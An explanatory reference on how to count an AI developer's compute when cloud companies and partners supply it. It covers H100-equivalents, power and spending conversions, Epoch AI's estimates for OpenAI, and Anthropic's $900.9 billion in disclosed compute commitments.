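# Measuring an AI developer's compute when others supply part of it

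## What is counted, and in what units

Compute means either the computing capacity available for AI work or the amount of calculation done with that capacity. Developers of large AI models need it for research, training (setting a model's parameters from data) and inference (running the finished model for users). It comes from specialised processors, usually called AI chips or GPUs. The company that builds a model often does not own the chips it uses.

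OpenAI is the clearest example of how counting chips by owner differs from counting them by user. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Cloud companies owned almost all of these chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main ones. OpenAI therefore has almost no chips when they are counted by owner, but about 1.74 million H100 equivalents when they are counted by user. Both counts are correct, but adding a list of owners to a list of users counts the same machines twice. Companies in this market add to the confusion by saying they "buy" cloud compute when they rent it.

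When a lab is part of a larger company, counting chips by owner overstates the lab's compute instead of understating it. Google owns more AI chips than OpenAI rents, but it leases many of them to outside customers or uses them internally for other purposes, so its lab, Google DeepMind, has far less compute than Google's total.

### Capacity and work done

Capacity is a stock, measured on a given date, while work done is a flow, measured over a period. Work is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of the kind used to train a model, and capacity is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Even specialists confuse the two abbreviations. For example, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, defines FLOP in a footnote as operations per second, but its equations treat FLOP as a count and express capacity in FLOP per year.

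One H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is a trillion operations) in 8-bit arithmetic, so OpenAI's fleet, counted as 1.74 million H100s, has a combined peak of about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's whole fleet could do that much computation in about 40 hours at peak speed, or in five days at a third of peak.

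Multiplying a developer's capacity by a year gives a poor estimate of the training compute of any one of its models, because much of that capacity goes to other work. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Even within research and development, the final training run that produces a released model accounts for less than half of compute spending. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases this finding on evidence that became available after two developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the stock market, and notes that companies spend heavily on experiments before the final run.

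### H100-equivalents, gigawatts and dollars

Fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, so a chip count alone is a poor measure of compute. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, weights each chip by its speed. To calculate it, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. A dense rate excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. For example, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 4,614 teraFLOP/s in the 8-bit format FP8 for the TPUv7, which is also sold as TPU7x or Ironwood. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s gives 2.33, so a million TPUv7s amount to about 2.3 million H100e.

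The ratio between two chips depends on the number format. A format with fewer bits stores each number less precisely, and most recent chips run faster in it. Ironwood's 16-bit peak is 2,307 teraFLOP/s, half its 8-bit peak. The same Google table gives the preceding generation, Trillium, 918 teraFLOP/s in both formats, so one Ironwood is worth 2.5 Trilliums in 16-bit work and 5 in FP8. Comparisons with conventional supercomputers are even more misleading, because their speeds are reported at 64 bits. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* points out that a system with 100 petaflops at 64 bits is more powerful than one with 100 petaflops at 8. *GATE* uses about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an H100, half the 8-bit figure, so mixing the two figures would cause a factor-of-two error.

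Companies disclose power more often than chip counts. The most useful power figure is IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. A facility's total power is higher because it includes cooling and other loads, and Epoch AI allows for a ratio of 1.1 to 1.7 between the two. Converting IT power to H100e requires knowing which chips are in use. On Epoch AI's assumptions, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server, while a GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore supports roughly 690 H100e with H100s, 1,210 with GB200s, and 750 with Amazon's Trainium2. The figure of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI comes from this kind of conversion, starting from a disclosed 1.9 gigawatts. Because H100e per megawatt depends on the chip, OpenAI's growth differs between the two units. Between the end of 2023 and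 the end of 2025, its power rose about 9.5 times and its H100e about 17 times.

Dollars are the most widely reported unit and the hardest to use here, because a price depends on the terms of supply as well as the amount of compute. For late 2025, Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid around $1.34 per H100e-hour for rented chips. It estimates that Google's cost for DeepMind may be under $1, since Google mostly runs chips it designed and pays no cloud company's profit margin. A billion dollars a year would pay for about 85,000 H100e at the first price and more than 114,000 at the second. Purchase prices have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* counts only the chip or module, not the rest of the server, and for Google and Amazon, which did not sell their chips directly, it uses what they paid their manufacturing partners. Donated computing time may have no price, or only a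 list price that no large customer would pay.

### What peak speed leaves out

An H100e figure is based on the speed in a chip's specification, but whether a real workload comes near that speed depends on other parts of the machine. According to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, arithmetic speed, memory and network bandwidth together determine what a workload can achieve.

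The most obvious omission is memory. The H200 is an updated H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data counts each as one H100e, though a large model that fits on a few H200s may need more H100s. The same document calls networking equipment "vitally important" for building clusters but mostly leaves it out, which is reasonable because its purpose is to estimate numbers of chips. Networking still matters to a developer because, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains, chips with slow links between them spend part of a training run waiting for data.

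Configuration and software also affect how much useful work hardware does. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of an Nvidia platform that splits inference between two groups of GPUs, one for the memory-heavy phase and one for the arithmetic-heavy phase. Operators get much more out of the hardware this way, though its peak FLOP/s doesn't change.

The size of the resulting error depends on the workload. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks in many steps) grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Using H100e as a proxy for the ability to serve such models would have understated the growth factor by nearly half. H100e is adequate for comparing the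 sizes of fleets at one date, and no other unit has data for as many developers.

Engineers deal with part of the gap through utilisation, the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. The common version is model FLOPs utilisation:

MFU = (model FLOP ÷ elapsed time) ÷ vendor's peak FLOP/s

A utilisation rate divides the arithmetic that the model's design implies by the peak on the specification sheet. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that vendors' peaks are an unstable baseline across systems because they depend on precision conventions and reporting conditions, and prefers to divide by energy. The objection is fair, but the measure can still be used for counting, because a peak and a utilisation rate that share the same baseline multiply to the right amount of work. An 8-bit peak should therefore never be paired with a utilisation rate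 measured against a 16-bit peak.

### Effective compute and usable compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. *GATE* writes this factor as S(t), measured in effective FLOP per FLOP. One operation at time t is worth S(t) operations with a reference method. H(t) is the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides, so one effective FLOP per year costs 1 ÷ (H × S) dollars. The studies that *GATE* cites find that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, which means efficiency grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year.

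*GATE* acknowledges that a single factor is a simplification. The factor reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and doesn't capture that an improvement may help more at one scale of computation than at another. Forecasting models still use the concept because it combines hardware and methods in one variable.

People also use "effective" loosely for compute that a developer can access. A better word is "usable", meaning physical compute that is running and that the developer can direct to its own work. A developer with 100,000 H100e on contract, of which 60,000 are switched on, has 60,000 H100e of usable compute, however good its algorithms are.

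The distinction matters for supplied compute because a change of supplier can alter the physical side, including the number and type of chips, when they start and who may interrupt them. The algorithmic factor comes from the developer's methods, which it keeps when it moves from one cloud to another. *GATE* has a related asymmetry: new hardware improves only the chips bought from then on, whereas better software raises the yield of every chip already in place, including rented ones.

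The separation is imperfect. Code tuned for Nvidia chips may run badly on a TPU, so changing supplier can cause a loss that chip numbers don't capture. That loss belongs under utilisation. The opposite mistake is to count one gain twice. Lu avoids this by defining compute against a dense reference version of the model, so that savings from skipping part of the network or using coarser number formats count as efficiency and don't change the definition of compute. Another convention would also work, provided that it counts each improvement in only one place.

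### The stages at which a count can be taken

A chip passes through several stages before it does any work for a developer, and published totals come from all of them.

Announced capacity is what a company has publicly said it intends to build or buy. Contracted capacity is covered by an agreement with a supplier but may not exist yet. For example, OpenAI signed a deal for AMD chips in late 2025, but Epoch AI assumes that neither those nor the other non-Nvidia chips in OpenAI's agreements reached significant scale that year.

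Capacity counts as delivered once chips have left the chip maker, and as operational once someone has installed and powered them. Estimates of delivered capacity usually rest on vendors' revenue, and the customer who takes delivery may be a server manufacturer with no data centre. CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in 2025 and later at "within weeks", but delays can run longer. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 deployments by months. When sales are growing fast, such lags make operational capacity much smaller than delivered capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If deployment lags sales by one quarter, about 16 million were running, and with a lag of two quarters, about 12 million.

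Some operational chips run a developer's models but are not under its control. For example, a cloud company may host the models for its own customers on machines that the developer cannot switch to research. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding these chips changes its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25%.

The last quantity is capacity in use, meaning the chips that are busy at a given moment. Almost no published figures measure this. When Epoch AI writes that a developer "uses" some number of H100e, it means that the chips are available to that developer, so a rented chip that sits idle overnight still counts.

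Some sources of compute skip one or more stages. A lab inside a parent company may have no contract for its chips, and a donor can give a lab time on machines that have already been running for years.

### A general formula

The formula below is this reference's own synthesis. Its nearest published relative is Epoch AI's model of Google DeepMind, which starts from the chips Google owns, takes the share in operation, and then takes DeepMind's share of those. For each source of compute:

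usable H100e = chips × H100e per chip × operational share × share allotted to the developer

The sum over all sources is the developer's capacity. Two further steps turn it into work:

work done (FLOP) = capacity × hours × 3,600 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilisation

effective compute = work done × algorithmic factor

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds, and 1.979 × 10¹⁵ is the H100's peak in FLOP/s. If utilisation differs much between sources, the multiplication has to be done separately for each source before the results are added.

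Consider a hypothetical developer with three sources of compute. It has a contract for 40,000 chips, each rated at 2.5 H100e, and the supplier has switched on three-quarters of them. A donor has given it 43.8 million H100-hours to use over a year, which equals 5,000 H100s running for all 8,760 hours. It also has a half share in a cluster of 50,000 H100s, 80% of which are running.

| Source | Chips | H100e per chip | Operational share | Share allotted | Usable H100e |
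|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 40,000 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 75,000 |
| Gift of GPU-hours | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Common cluster | 50,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20,000 |
| Total | | | | | 100,000 |

If nothing changes for a year and utilisation is 40%, the developer performs about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If its methods are three times as efficient as those of the reference year, that is 7.5 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP.

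The gift is the hardest source to put in the table because it is an amount of work, while the other two are capacities. It adds 5,000 H100e if the developer spreads it over the year, but using the same number of hours in one quarter adds 20,000 H100e for those three months and nothing afterwards.

Other conventions give different totals for this developer. The total is zero if only hardware it owns is counted. A press release could give a total of 155,000 H100e by including the full contract and the whole cluster. A cautious analyst might count only 80,000 if the cluster's owner can reclaim the developer's half at short notice. If the owner does reclaim it at the start of the year, the developer loses a fifth of its physical compute and, with its algorithmic factor still at three, a fifth of its effective compute.

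## OpenAI: from gigawatts of rented data centres to chips

OpenAI reports its compute in gigawatts, not chips. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. She used the figures to argue that OpenAI's revenue rises in step with its compute, and described the company's approach as "partnering rather than owning".

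The figures are for the end of each year. Friar doesn't specify this, but an OpenAI chart that Epoch AI reproduces labels them "ending GW" and marks the 2025 value as an estimate. The date matters when a fleet triples in a year, because one that grows at a constant percentage rate from 0.6 to 1.9 GW averages only about 1.1 GW over that year.

### The power method

To turn 1.9 GW into chips, Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range, draws values from all the ranges, and reports the median result and the interval that holds 90% of the results. These are the inputs and results for the end of 2025:

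| Quantity | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Rounding error | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Factor for IT or facility power | 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Factor for other errors in OpenAI's figure | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Resulting IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Deployment lag | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| Overhead on server power | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
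| OpenAI's compute | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e |

Friar does not say whether her figure is IT power or the power of the whole facility. If it is facility power, IT power is lower by a factor that Epoch AI puts at 1.1 to 1.7, and the chip count falls in proportion. At a factor of 1.7, OpenAI would have just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI gives the facility reading a 10% probability, because technology companies more often quote IT power and a total near 1 million looks surprisingly low. That 10% accounts for much of the long lower tail in the power range.

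Rounding matters less for 2025 than for earlier years. OpenAI appears to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, so each figure could be off by up to 50 MW, which is under 3% of the 1.9 GW for 2025 but 25% of the 0.2 GW for 2023. The 9.5-fold growth Friar reported between those years could therefore be anything from about 7.4-fold to 13-fold. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart and found that their heights match the rounded labels, so the chart adds no precision. The factor for other errors raises the estimate slightly, which is why the modelled power is higher than the disclosed power. Epoch AI offers little evidence for this upward adjustment.

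The next step is to work out which chips draw this power. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia sold that year, excluding models made for the Chinese market. It also assumes that those chips stay in the fleet, since OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes five-year contracts as typical.

Epoch AI divides OpenAI's new power among chip types in proportion to each type's share of the total power of the chips Nvidia sold. Suppose that in one year Nvidia sold a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s at 1,000 watts each, and that OpenAI added 100 MW. H100s account for 60% of the total power of the chips sold, so Epoch AI would estimate that OpenAI added 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s, or 40,000 chips of each type.

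OpenAI's gigawatts describe equipment already in use, so Epoch AI doesn't discount them for chips awaiting installation, as it would if it started from chip sales. Deployment lag affects only which quarters' sales supplied the year's additions. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, around the end of 2024, so a longer lag means that more of OpenAI's 2025 additions were older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and fewer were Blackwells. According to Epoch AI, uncertainty about the lag moves the count to between 0.83 and 1.16 times its central value.

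The last input to the model is watts per chip. For each chip type, Epoch AI divides the power of the most common server by the number of GPUs in it, which gives 1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 for a GB200. Multiplying by 1.14 to cover the rest of the computing equipment gives the figures of about 1,450 and 2,090 watts in the previous section. Uncertainty in the multiplier could change the chip count by about 15% in either direction.

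A hand calculation gives a similar result. In a simplified mix that Epoch AI borrows for its Anthropic estimate, OpenAI had 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. One Blackwell and 1.48 Hoppers together draw about 4,240 watts and count as 4.01 H100e, or 945 H100e per megawatt. At 1,950 MW, that makes 1.84 million H100e. The full model's 1.74 million is probably lower because it includes A100s, which the simplified mix leaves out.

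The assumption about the chip mix most needs questioning. OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025, which would be about 0.9 million H100e if it had all gone to Hoppers and about 1.6 million if it had all gone to GB200s. Epoch AI's estimates imply roughly 1.36 million. But OpenAI's mix may differ from that of Nvidia's average customer. Friar writes that the company trains models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure, so its mix is partly a choice. A very large customer may also get new chips early.

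The assumption that the fleet is mostly Nvidia chips has better support. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia disclosed that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in nearly the same words.

That assumption will fit later years less well. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports a six-year contract for 457 MW of AMD capacity, and ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* puts first access in the first half of 2027. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, notes that OpenAI plans to buy 2 GW of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. At about 750 H100e per megawatt, the Trainium2's ratio, 2 GW would be 1.5 million H100e, whereas the same power in GB200s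 would be 2.4 million. Newer Trainiums may provide more H100e per megawatt, but converting a gigawatt figure for 2027 will require knowing how much of it comes from each make of chip.

### The spending method

OpenAI's cloud bill provides another route to a chip count. Epoch AI starts from reported spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and in essence calculates:

H100e at year-end = annual spending rate at year-end ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

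OpenAI's compute spending rose quickly during 2025, so its annual rate in December was well above the year's total of $16.3 billion. If spending grew exponentially at the pace the two annual totals imply, 2.4-fold a year, the rate rose from about $10.2 billion a year at the start of 2025 to $24.4 billion at the end. At that year-end rate, Epoch AI's median of 1.64 million H100e corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. Dividing the annual total by the same price would give only 1.09 million H100e, which is closer to the average fleet during 2025 than to the fleet in December.

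A price of $1.70 per H100e-hour is plausible. Prices from an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey convert to $1.30 to $1.60, and a cloud bill may include services besides chips.

| Method | End of 2024 (90% interval) | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 4.5× |
| Spending | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) | 3.2× |

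The two medians differ by about 6% for 2025 and by about 32% for 2024. Epoch AI points out that the 2024 results are still reasonably consistent, because the wide spending-based interval nearly contains the power-based one. It does not identify a particular cause for the gap.

Rounding to 0.6 GW introduces an error of at most 50 MW, or about 8%, which is too small to explain the discrepancy. An error in the estimated year-end spending rate is a more likely cause. No one has reported what OpenAI was paying per month in December 2024, so the estimate comes from a smooth curve through two annual totals. If most of the growth in 2025 came late in the year, the rate at the start of the year was lower than the curve suggests, and so was the number of chips.

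Price could also explain the gap. On the smooth curve, 506,000 H100e implies a price of about $2.30 per H100e-hour, and a price of about $3.00 would lower the estimate to the power method's 384,000. One-year H100 rentals cost around $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to the low $2s during 2024. Epoch AI converts spending at the prices of the time, but a customer on long contracts may still be paying an older, higher price. Discounts like those OpenAI received in its early years would raise the estimate.

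The choice of method therefore affects estimates of OpenAI's computing growth more than estimates of its total computing power. Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 is based on the power method, while the median estimates from the spending method imply that it slightly more than tripled.

The power method doesn't require prices, but it depends on what OpenAI means by a gigawatt, which chips it rents and how much power they draw. The spending method uses prices instead of wattages, so the chip mix matters only through its effect on price. It also assumes a growth path within the year and a bill that consists mainly of payments for AI chips. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed year-end capacity directly.

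The power and spending estimates agree for 2025, which is good evidence, but somewhat weaker than it looks because the spending estimate is not a fully independent check on the power estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI explained that it interpreted OpenAI's gigawatts, an input to the power estimate, as IT power partly because this fits better with the spending estimate, which is based on GPU-hour prices.

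Reported spending could be checked against company accounts. For Anthropic's 2025 spending, Epoch AI used a press figure of $6.8 billion. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* gives $7.3 billion for compute and infrastructure together, about 7% more, from the company's own filing. An error of that size in OpenAI's reported spending would matter less than the uncertainty about price.

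### Models that Microsoft runs for its own customers

Neither method clearly covers cloud-hosted inference. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and runs them on its own machines. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's gigawatt figures probably leave these machines out. Its high estimate for them is roughly 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, or about 435,000 H100e, which would bring the total to 2.18 million. In May, it used 25% as its main figure and 50% as the upper bound. If the disclosed gigawatts already include Microsoft's machines, adding them would count them twice, and the fleet that OpenAI itself rents would be nearer 1.4 million.

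The chips Microsoft used to host OpenAI products arguably count toward OpenAI's compute because they served OpenAI's business. OpenAI uses part of its own fleet for inference to earn revenue, and it historically also received 20% of the revenue from the OpenAI products that Microsoft hosted. If Microsoft had not served those customers, OpenAI would have needed chips of its own for many of them.

On the other side, OpenAI neither paid for the machines nor decided what they ran, and it could not take them from Azure's customers for a month to train a model. Its 20% share was also likely well below the gross margin on its own products, so a chip at Microsoft was worth less to OpenAI than a chip it rented. These objections are decisive for estimating how much research OpenAI could do, but they matter little for estimating how much hardware runs its models worldwide, since a customer's request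 takes the same computation whoever pays for the server.

Anthropic's models also run on cloud companies' own services. Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales, pays for the compute, and records the cloud company's share as an expense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that this share appears under sales and marketing. Before 2026, by contrast, OpenAI booked only its own 20% share and recorded no compute cost.

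Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model, and that serving those customers costs $40. Under OpenAI's former arrangement, the developer books $20 of revenue and no compute. Under Anthropic's, it books $100 of revenue and $40 of compute. Anthropic reportedly gives its cloud partners about half the gross margin, so it would keep about $30 here. That is similar to OpenAI's $20, but only Anthropic's accounts would include any compute. OpenAI has estimated that its own accounting standards would have cut Anthropic's revenue run rate in early 2026 from $30 billion to $22 billion.

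Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so it includes this compute for Anthropic and excludes it for OpenAI. This is practical because reports of Anthropic's compute spending probably already include these machines. To estimate their share of Anthropic's compute, Epoch AI starts from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners in revenue shares in 2025. If that was 20 to 40% of the sales, the sales came to roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of inference revenue. Most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, so the machines behind those sales made up about 10% of its total compute.

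Following the accounts has the drawback that it compares two unlike quantities. Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. Applying one rule to both companies changes the ratio:

| Rule for cloud-hosted inference | OpenAI (H100e) | Anthropic (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it if the developer pays for it | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.5 |
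| Leave it out for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 1.6 |
| Count it for both | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 1.8 |

The last row uses the high estimate for Microsoft's machines, and the 10% figure for Anthropic is rough. Still, applying the same rule to both companies widens OpenAI's lead, whichever rule the analyst chooses. A strict count of usable compute would leave out any of these machines that Anthropic cannot move to research, even though it pays for them.

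### When the contract changes and the chips stay put

In October 2025, Microsoft announced that the revenue-sharing agreement would continue until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, a commitment to future capacity.

The companies renegotiated six months later. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would no longer pay OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, but the total is now capped. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft had been paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI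 products it resells on its cloud, and OpenAI gave up that share to end Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models.

These terms did not require any hardware to be moved or shut down, so whether OpenAI's compute changed depends on the counting rule. The total is the same before and after 27 April if an analyst counts the machines that OpenAI pays for, or those that it controls, because Microsoft's machines never met either test. An analyst who counts any machine that earns OpenAI revenue has to remove them. Using the figures for the end of 2025, that total would immediately fall by 20%, from 2.18 to 1.74 million H100e, even though Azure's customers could keep using the same models on the same hardware.

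A count can also rise without new chips. Amazon now also offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service. If OpenAI paid for the compute behind those sales, as Anthropic does, a rule that counts the compute a developer pays for would add Amazon's machines to OpenAI's total as soon as the arrangement began, even if those machines had been running other models for years.

A series over time should list cloud-hosted inference separately and record the date of any change in terms, so that readers can tell growth in hardware from a change in who pays. Epoch AI says it may track this compute as its own category, depending on the data. The spending method should also exclude OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, which do not buy chips. Counting them as part of the cloud bill would overstate OpenAI's compute.

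### What OpenAI has disclosed since

The figure of 1.9 GW remains the best basis for a count. OpenAI repeated it in an April 2026 memo to investors, described by Quartz, and forecast that capacity would reach the low double digits of gigawatts, then 30 GW by 2030. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, but secured capacity may not be running yet. Friar gave no new capacity figure in a further post in July, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), but she wrote that the company can "own, partner, or buy", so a future count by owner may no longer put OpenAI close to zero.

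A public prospectus might settle several of the questions above, including the size of the cloud bill and the treatment of Microsoft's sales. In June, Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* that OpenAI had filed its prospectus, but only confidentially. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out a stock market listing in 2026.

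The newer public figures are for spending. In testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put its compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 total. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple, provided that the additional money buys more compute per dollar. But Epoch AI noted in May that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30% during the year. Long contracts shield OpenAI from part of that rise, but how much is not public.

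Revenue is an even weaker guide to compute. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, reports third-quarter results for 2026 but no capacity figure. Friar's observation that revenue tracks compute could be used to estimate capacity, at the 2025 ratio of about $10.5 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt, but the result depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, some $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. At the 2025 ratio, the lower figure would imply 4.8 GW and the higher one 6.7 GW.

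## Anthropic: signed contracts against running capacity

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents nearly all of its computing capacity, as OpenAI does. Its stock market listing in November 2026 made many of its supply contracts public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments by 10 November, most of them for computing. At the end of 2025 it was running about 1.4 GW, which Epoch AI converts to 1.19 million H100e. Because the commitments cover almost two decades of future supply, an analyst can't relate them to the capacity running on a single day without knowing when each contract starts, what could stop it and what it pays for.

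### How the total reached $900.9 billion

The published totals for Anthropic's contracts differ because reporters saw different versions of its registration statement and added up different sets of contracts. A company must file this statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. Even the last amendment, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), has a warning on its cover that the information is incomplete and may change. Trading began two days after that amendment.

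The lowest total comes from the confidential draft. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), a Reuters report, gives at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to the chip maker Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, and more than $20 billion expected for AMD. These add up to $518.2 billion, so the stated minimum includes the maximum amount for xAI and an estimate for AMD. The other four amounts make up 80% of the total, the share Reuters describes as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The Information reported a nearly identical $517 billion in September, and a capacity of 14.8 GW.

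Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal saw a later draft in October and counted more than $600 billion. The increase matches the $86 billion that the draft attributes to two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. When the prospectus became public, Tom's Hardware totaled its nine largest deals at $782 billion to $807 billion. That sum includes $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031 at prices that Anthropic could only estimate. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that MarketWatch's similar figure of up to $807 billion mixes commitments with potential spending.

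Anthropic left its own total commitments blank until 2 November, when it gave a figure of $895.4 billion. This covers purchase commitments and leases signed by 30 September, as well as those signed later, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that the figure excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed value.

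| Published | Total | Coverage | Runs to | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, from the confidential draft | At least $518 billion | Six partners | 2036 | About 80% non-cancelable or payable regardless of use |
| October, from a later draft | Over $600 billion | Apparently the same six, plus Nscale and Lambda | 2036 | About $450 billion non-cancelable |
| 26 October, press sum | $782–807 billion | Nine named deals, one of them an estimate for TPUs | 2036 | A mix of minimums, maximums and estimates |
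| 2 November, company total | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases with a fixed value | 2045 | $213.8 billion conditional or open to termination |
| 10 November, company total | $900.9 billion | As on 2 November | 2045 | As on 2 November, but Lambda had missed a deadline |

The rise from $518 billion to $895 billion looks like five weeks of extraordinary deal-making, but a large part of it is a change of definition. The named contracts account for some of the growth:

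| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Six partners in the September draft | 518.2 |
| Larger amounts for Google (10.2), Microsoft (13.5) and xAI (36.0) | +59.7 |
| Nscale (44.6) and Lambda (41.3) | +85.9 |
| AMD, which has no fixed amount | −20.0 |
| All other purchase commitments and leases | +251.6 |
| Company total on 2 November | 895.4 |

This breakdown assumes that Anthropic's total includes the xAI contract at its maximum. If it includes less, the line for other commitments is larger.

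Much of that line was already in place on 30 June, when Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun. At most $161 billion of this was for Broadcom equipment, so the six-partner total omitted at least $160 billion of other leases. More than 40% of the $377 billion increase therefore comes from wider coverage. The remainder, a little over $200 billion, is roughly in line with the $245 billion of new minimum commitments that Tom's Hardware finds Anthropic signed between the end of June and late October.

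The other leases are probably mostly for buildings. Some commitments run to 2045, but none of the named chip and cloud contracts runs beyond April 2036, so the longest commitments must come from other contracts. Anthropic has also been contracting for whole data centres. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express mentions a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack and sites that two former cryptocurrency miners, TeraWulf and Hut 8, are building.

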